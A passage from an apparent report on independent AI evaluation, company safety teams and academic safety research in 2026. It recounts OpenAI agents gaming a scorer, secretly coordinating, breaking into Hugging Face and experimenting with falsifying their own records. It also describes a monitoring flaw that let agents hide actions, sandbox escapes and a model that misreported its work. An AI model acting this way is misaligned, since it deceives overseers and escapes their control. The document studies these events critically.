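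Counting cheating as failure keeps the result comparable with those for earlier models, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding a fault in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied those scores.

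METR was also partly reassured, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar cheating itself. This suggested that the company might notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. Testing before release could not show whether it had without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### The Hugging Face investigation

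OpenAI gave outsiders more of that access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days on site at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They read messages between the agents, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

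The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's developers estimated that this was impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared store of software packages, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files.

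About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small experiments in doing so. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

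OpenAI published its own report on the same day. One contribution from Wijk and colleagues, the outside evaluators, was better evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. Such a search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but attacked nobody. After the evaluators noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which they already had. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. OpenAI could have done this check itself, but readers would have had to trust that it had not picked convenient transcripts.

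The investigation covered much less than the whole incident because OpenAI set the dates, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's planned repairs were also out of scope, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. In July, METR had proposed a fuller type of investigation to determine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The six days at OpenAI produced a good account of what the agents did but hardly any evidence about how training had made them do it.

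The three investigators also could not read all of the more than a thousand transcripts themselves, as many were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One of these agents summarised an attempt to plant malicious code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. Future investigators could reduce this risk by having a model from a different developer repeat part of the analysis.

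### When evaluators cause the incident

Outside testers can also create the danger they are looking for. Working with Irregular, Anthropic ran the misconfigured tests that connected Claude to the real internet. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems as a result. METR is investigating those incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that activity in tests at two of its outside partners had also gone beyond the intended boundaries.

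Irregular is a security company, so a rule that only experts may run such tests would not have prevented the mistake. METR has also had security problems. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

These cases complicate the argument for giving more organisations access. A second evaluator may catch what the first one missed, but each extra copy of a model with its safeguards off needs its own sandbox and monitoring. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to be selective about testers, which makes it harder to tell when they are avoiding one who might criticise them.

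### Money, access, publication and staff

A donor-funded evaluator can still depend on a company for things other than money. The terms of METR's work varied a good deal in 2026, even with the same developer.

| Work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model over the internet, its written reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
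| Hugging Face investigation, July and August | Transcripts, agents' messages and staff, on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could state whether this affected its conclusions |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, with Redwood, July and August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | METR and Redwood published a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions |
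| Study of Anthropic's speed of development, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything; METR could state whether findings depended on it |

METR says OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol post but did not use the review to change any conclusion. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

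In the monitoring test, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The test helped OpenAI find faults it had missed, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it repaired them.

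In its study of Anthropic, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in its research. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

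That is a good reason not to publish a method for speeding up AI research, but a weaker reason to keep the evidence from everyone. Thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report, which would let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Relying on developers for access can influence evaluators even if nobody uses a veto. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit this pressure so openly. Models with published weights are an exception, because nobody needs the developer's permission to test them. METR's *Featured Research* lists its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement.

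The people involved often know one another. Barnes came to evaluation from OpenAI, and Cotra came from Open Philanthropy, which used to donate to OpenAI. Mikita Balesni left Apollo for OpenAI. Someone who has worked at a developer knows which documents to ask for, so a ban on former employees would make evaluations worse. A waiting period before evaluators could assess a former employer, or join a company they had just assessed, would do less harm.

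### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of the largest American AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It is voluntary and does not specify who should pay evaluators, what they may see or whom they should report to.

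Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition, but it has many more employees than any non-profit evaluator. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding.

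OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks differ considerably, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
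- **Transluce**, a research laboratory, has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons,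 as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

The rule about staff matters more because OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who saw the dispute may hesitate to tell an assessor anything unwelcome.

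The agreements do improve on earlier practice. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet, whereas the new assessors can examine unfinished models and, in some cases, training data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to work more closely with the assessors.

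The agreements mostly cover measuring models and include little auditing of the company. Thezvi notes that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although Transluce comes close by examining the company's tests. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A customer who reads "external auditor" in the accord would probably expect someone to check OpenAI's safety practices too.

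### Audits in state law

State legislators have considered bills that would write outside audits into law, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315. Both Californian bills date from 2025. The original SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them.

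Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, which the White House accord does not, but it would also give them a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. Banks similarly looked for lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when they could choose and pay the agency that graded the securities they sold. A register of auditors makes misconduct easier to trace, but it would not remove this incentive. The state would address it more directly by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the developer.

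## Safety teams inside AI companies

An outside auditor may find a fault in a closed model, but only the developer can retrain it to remove the fault. A company's own safety staff can change the training, examine what happens inside the model, build protections into the product and argue for a delay before the public knows the model exists.

OpenAI's safety staff did most of these things while preparing GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), they trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also wrote a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard or impossible tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted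 such an attack in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did not attempt one in any run.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models. Somebody testing the same model over the internet would see its answers, and perhaps its written reasoning, but not this internal activity.

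Even so, a company can be wrong about its own model. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models in UK AISI's simulations of attacks on software suppliers. Both assessments may be correct, because a model that avoids one kind of misbehaviour may not avoid another.

### Four kinds of work

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the intended aims and look for ways to check whether they do. Safeguards staff protect the product against misuse. In a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described how these staff set usage rules, monitor how people use the models, act against rule-breakers, and pass on what they learn to teams working on earlier stages. Capability testers measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Governance staff write the company's safety rules, document the test results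 and put the decisions to its leaders.

| Function | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researchers under Mia Glaese, head of research and safety | Alignment and interpretability researchers | AGI Alignment group |
| Safeguards | Safety Systems, under Saachi Jain | Safeguards team, under Dave Orr | Gemini Safety group |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Preparedness, under Dylan Scandinaro | Frontier Red Team | Frontier Safety group |
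| Governance | Advisory group, executives and a board committee | Executives, under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Internal review councils |

The Google DeepMind column is based on a description its researchers published in August 2024, and the company may have reorganised since. The teams are also less separate than they appear in the table. For example, if capability testers find that a model can write working attacks, the safeguards staff have to build a filter and the alignment researchers may have to change the training.

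OpenAI and DeepMind already had small groups of safety researchers in 2017, when they worked together on learning from human preferences. As the models became products, safety work split into separate teams. By the end of 2023 OpenAI had a Safety Systems team for existing products such as ChatGPT, a Preparedness team for the next frontier models and a Superalignment team for future machines far more capable than people, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought its safety measures were insufficient. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026.

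OpenAI brought its safety and research teams closer together in July 2026. Glaese, previously head of alignment, took charge of both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems since 2024, left, and Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo obtained by Wired, in which chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever. Safety staff inside the research organisation should hear about a risky training run early enough to change it, but their objections now go to an executive who is also responsible for research.

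### Safety frameworks

A developer's published safety framework sets out the protections required at each level of capability. This gives the safety team's test results some formal weight, because an executive who wants to ignore a result has to break a written rule or change it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", this also applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

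- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might meet this definition, and began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools instead of only its training and evaluations. On 1 September it confirmed the rating. It also judged Astra's safeguards good enough, and began releasing the model that week. Reaching the highest threshold therefore added protections and delayed the release by some weeks, and the release depended on OpenAI's judgement of what "sufficiently" means.

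The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes the first judgement and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI created that committee in May 2024, its leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release. This gives safety staff recourse if executives overrule them, provided that the committee hears about the disagreement.

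Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The new version relies on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

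Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company does not slow its rivals. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so in a close race none would ever have to stop. Under a similar exception in its framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

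Before the rewrite, Anthropic staff who found that they could not control a model could point to a rule that required a pause. Now they have to persuade executives who are also thinking about competitors. Outsiders can use the published risk reports to criticise the company's reasoning, as METR has done, but they cannot force it to stop a training run.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which was previously voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with this law and the EU's code of practice. The California law makes it riskier for developers to break their commitments, but it mostly enforces commitments they wrote themselves. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

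### Superalignment and its 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

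The team had famous leaders and a public promise, but no decision at OpenAI depended on its results. It studied machines that did not yet exist, so the company could postpone the work without delaying a product. The company could use chips the team did not get to train or run models that customers were paying for. A less prestigious capability tester may have more influence, because the framework requires a test result before the company can launch.

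Alignment research at OpenAI continued after Superalignment ended, because some of the team's people and projects moved to other teams. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. The end of Superalignment showed that nobody outside OpenAI could make its leaders deliver the fifth of the company's computing power that they had publicly promised the team.

### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

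Two years later OpenAI gave up computing time for safety on a much larger scale. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely restart. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

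OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and product work during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but neither was stopping.

OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, then set teams of AI agents to break out of its own sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.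 One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the fix also helped other companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Staff below the top level now have some power to stop work. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is right for a fast-moving incident. But OpenAI has not said who proposed either of its two pauses of the whole training programme in 2026, or whether anyone objected.

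Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a safety team's influence, because it followed pre-release tests. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

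Scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. A model that takes unauthorised actions and misreports them is also a poor product, so the safety and sales staff may both have wanted it scrapped. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team distrusted, with a rival about to launch.

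Jain explained the decision to the press, which suggests that Safety Systems had a large part in it, but under OpenAI's framework the leadership has the final say. In 2024 the leaders let a safety team dissolve, and in 2026 they held back a model that had failed safety tests. Better procedures may partly explain the difference, but much of it is due to the Hugging Face incident, because another escape would have been very damaging to the company.

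David Robinson, who resigned in October, did not think the change had gone far enough. He was a safety employee in Safety Systems, though not its head. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he demanded that companies rely more on safety experts from other fields, and said they need new science to make sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching before they build much more capable systems.

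OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its record in 2026 supports this, but two of its three best-known decisions to slow down that year followed an incident, so the record does not rebut Robinson's complaint about fixing problems only as they arise.

### What the companies published, 2022 to 2024

The subjects that companies research are another sign of what they want from their safety staff. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, counting a paper if a company had published it or employed its first author. They found 80 papers and put each into the category that fitted it best.

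| Approach | Papers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on human preferences even when people struggle to judge the answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's weights into concepts that people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Prevent bad behaviour on unusual inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities |
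| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power |
| Honest AI | 3 | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | Build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous abilities from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Create small examples of deceptive AI on which to test remedies |
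| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do |

Human feedback and interpretability together account for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues attributed such differences to three incentives: the company's reputation, present or expected regulation, and whether the research makes the product more useful. Training on human preferences serves the first and third, since it makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer and more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly without support from governments, charities or universities.

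The count measures how much companies publish rather than how much effort they put in. A company may keep a robustness method secret so that attackers cannot study it, or may not bother to write a paper. A long project and a small experiment also count the same. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of staff and executives because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of subject.

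Nobody appears to have repeated the count, so the shares are out of date. Some of the gaps have narrowed. The three companies had published nothing on controlling untrusted models by July 2024, but two years later OpenAI was using a fifth as much computing power to monitor some of its models as to run them. Delaney and colleagues had not listed control among the subjects they expected companies to keep neglecting, and that judgement has held up well.

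The lack of research on multi-agent safety seemed a mostly theoretical problem in 2024, but much less so after OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* now lists a study that found teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This is a single study rather than a research programme, but companies that sell teams of agents now have a commercial reason to do more research.

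### Automated alignment researchers

Companies have also begun to use AI models to do alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic built agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again on one open problem: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented the work as a possible way for alignment research to keep up with models that already help build their successors.

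A larger study followed in August, covering ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, an agent running Claude devised a way to train the fault out of a model, received a score and used it to improve the next attempt. The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. If a model starts at *b* out of 100 and ends at *s*, the share closed is (*s* − *b*) / (100 − *b*).

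Anthropic compared how well Claude and six experienced safety researchers, working under the same rules, could correct deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on average over several runs, and the researchers' methods closed 20 per cent. A model that started at 40 out of 100 would end at 91 with Claude's methods and 52 with the researchers'.

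Claude benefited from submitting more than 150 attempts in one run and from being compared on the same benchmarks that the methods were trained against, advantages that have little to do with insight. Across the study, the agents took an average of about six hours of trial and error to beat the best human ideas. Giving them human-written ideas to start from did not help. This suggests that persistence can matter more than experience on problems where attempts can be scored quickly and clearly.

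Repeatedly trying to raise a score can also lead to reward hacking, so the researchers checked whether the improvements were real. The best method still made the model safer in a separate audit of its behaviour over longer conversations. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, though that is still far smaller than a frontier model.

Anthropic then ran an experiment closer to its production work, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to do the alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. With only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model's alignment scores close to those of the version Anthropic had released. The test covered only the same ten failures, so a model could do well on it and still be dangerous in ways it did not measure.

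People chose the ten failures and decided how to score them, and human safety staff may remain most useful for this kind of work. Anthropic has suggested that Claude might one day align its stronger successors directly. A hidden fault in the weaker model could then pass into the stronger one, and staff would have to catch it with tests that neither model had learned to recognise.

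## AI safety research in universities

Anthropic's automated researchers worked on failures that a program could score within hours. Universities are better suited to questions that take years to answer and may never improve a product. A professor can choose such a question regardless of its effect on sales, train doctoral students to work on it, and publish the answer even if it embarrasses an AI developer.

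Company researchers have less freedom to publish than university researchers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers took on. This is one anonymous account, and companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research can also make a model more capable, so publishing it may help competitors.

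Academics usually submit their work to peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. The process is slow, but it forces authors to answer people who don't already agree with them.

### What universities lack

In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence AI research in universities, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024, 90 per cent of notable AI models came from companies. Computer science departments are not set up to buy the chips needed to train a frontier model. The average doctoral stipend in the subject is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

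Universities publish a lot of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each among its authors' institutions. The universities in the sample produced the equivalent of 438 papers on safety and reliability, compared with 255 from the companies. Safety was a larger share of the companies' papers (20 per cent) than of the universities' (14 per cent).

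The shortage of computing power is a bigger problem for training models than for testing them. Many university departments could afford the computing for a test such as UK AISI's Zero Energy. But developers seldom give academics access to a model before its release, and more computing power doesn't make up for that lack of access.

### Four research groups

Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His research includes the "off-switch game", a mathematical model of when a machine should let a person turn it off. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. If it acts without asking, the expected gain is 2 points. If it lets an owner with perfect judgement decide, the expected gain is 6, because the owner will block the action whenever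 it would do harm. If the owner judges wrongly a proportion *e* of the time, the expected gain is 6 − 10*e*. The machine therefore does better by ignoring an owner who is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The argument can be checked by hand and applies to machines in general, not to a particular product.

Vince Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. He uses game theory to study the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and how a system could combine the values of many people. His work on interacting systems helps fill a gap that Delaney and colleagues found in company research.

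At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. He and Ramesh Johari are also working with the statistician John Duchi on what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Sycophancy is one sign that reflecting those preferences is difficult.

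Qian Lu and Vasile Palade at Coventry University work in the safety-critical tradition. With Huw Davis, they study the risks of using AI-generated data to develop self-driving cars. For example, a carmaker with few photographs of snow-covered stop signs might generate more. If the generator draws the snow unrealistically, the car could pass its tests and still miss real signs. Several carmakers using the same generator could share this fault.

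### A question for a university and one for an institute

A doctoral student could study whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is lying. The student could instruct a small model with published weights to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, and record its internal activity. The student could then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish truthful from false answers using this activity, and test it on new topics. A later chapter of the thesis might examine whether further training lets the model evade detection by the probe.

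Delaney and colleagues single out research on model internals as well suited to academia because it does not require the largest models and produces publishable results. Researchers can study probes without a developer's permission, and a probe that fails in an interesting way still merits a paper. The main weakness is that a probe that works on a small model may not work on a frontier model.

Universities are poorly placed to study whether a developer can safely release its next model. UK AISI had four days in November 2026 to test GPT-6.2 Astra. A university would need the same early access, a secure place to run a model with its safeguards off, and staff who could drop their teaching at short notice. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and customers would be using the model by then.

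### The insularity argument

In December 2025 Celia Ford argued in Transformer that AI safety researchers had escaped these delays by building a separate community. They publish on their own forums, train newcomers in their own programmes and get most of their money from donors connected to effective altruism. Many are also friends, housemates or partners. Ford acknowledged that this makes collaboration quick, but thought it left ideas with too little scrutiny, concentrated research on a few topics and made outsiders distrustful. She is somewhat independent of the people she criticises, although Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of those donors.

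The best evidence for her view comes from safety researchers outside universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked them why they did not publish papers in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because researchers who talk only to colleagues will rarely meet anyone who thinks the whole project is mistaken.

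Peer review would probably have caught some of the problems Ford describes. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. A reviewer who knew the older literature would have noticed this. Other researchers warned that studies of "scheming" by AI models risked repeating the mistakes of scientists who, fifty years earlier, had read too much into apes' use of language. A sceptical reviewer could have asked how often a model behaves the same way under ordinary instructions, or asked for a more cautious description of the behaviour.

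Peer review would still have missed some mistakes. Delaney and colleagues published their count of company papers without journal review, and faulty code made the first version leave out some relevant papers. They issued a corrected version on 25 September 2024 and explained the error. A reviewer who read only the text would almost certainly have missed it, and reviewers seldom run the code behind a paper. Peer review in computer science is also under strain, and some overworked academics have had ChatGPT write their reviews.

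Fast publication is most clearly useful after an incident. METR and Redwood researchers published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, the month after it happened and before OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run. Three months of review would have made the report too late to inform that decision. By contrast, developers can use a theory of why training produces misaligned models whenever it appears, and may rely on it for years, so a delay does less harm and an undetected mistake does more.

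Nobody appears to have measured whether safety research outside journals contains more errors than research in them. For a fair comparison, reviewers would have to judge papers from both without knowing their source, and someone would have to repeat a sample of the experiments. The available evidence consists of individual cases. Popular work attracts criticism. In January 2026, for example, Nathan Witkin argued in *Transformer* that the design of METR's time-horizon benchmark was not good enough to justify how heavily people rely on it. But the founders of the new Alignment Journal say that online work often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular. The most likely reason an obscure forum post has drawn no criticism is that few experts have read it.

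The journal's founders want to provide the benefits of review without the usual delays. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper, with more for careful or prompt work. One reviewer will also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a trial on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, reviews and summaries cost about $850 a paper. The founders were pleased with the summaries, but had not yet surveyed the participants or reported how many errors the reviewers found.

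Several of the Alignment Journal's editors are professors, including Hadfield-Menell and Van Roy, which should bring in people from outside the forums. Its first-year money comes from a fund for AI safety donors, so it is less independent of the field's usual funders. The editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model or benchmark, so they will decline most capability evaluations without sending them to reviewers. The tests that METR and UK AISI publish will therefore still have no regular peer review.

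### Public grants to academics

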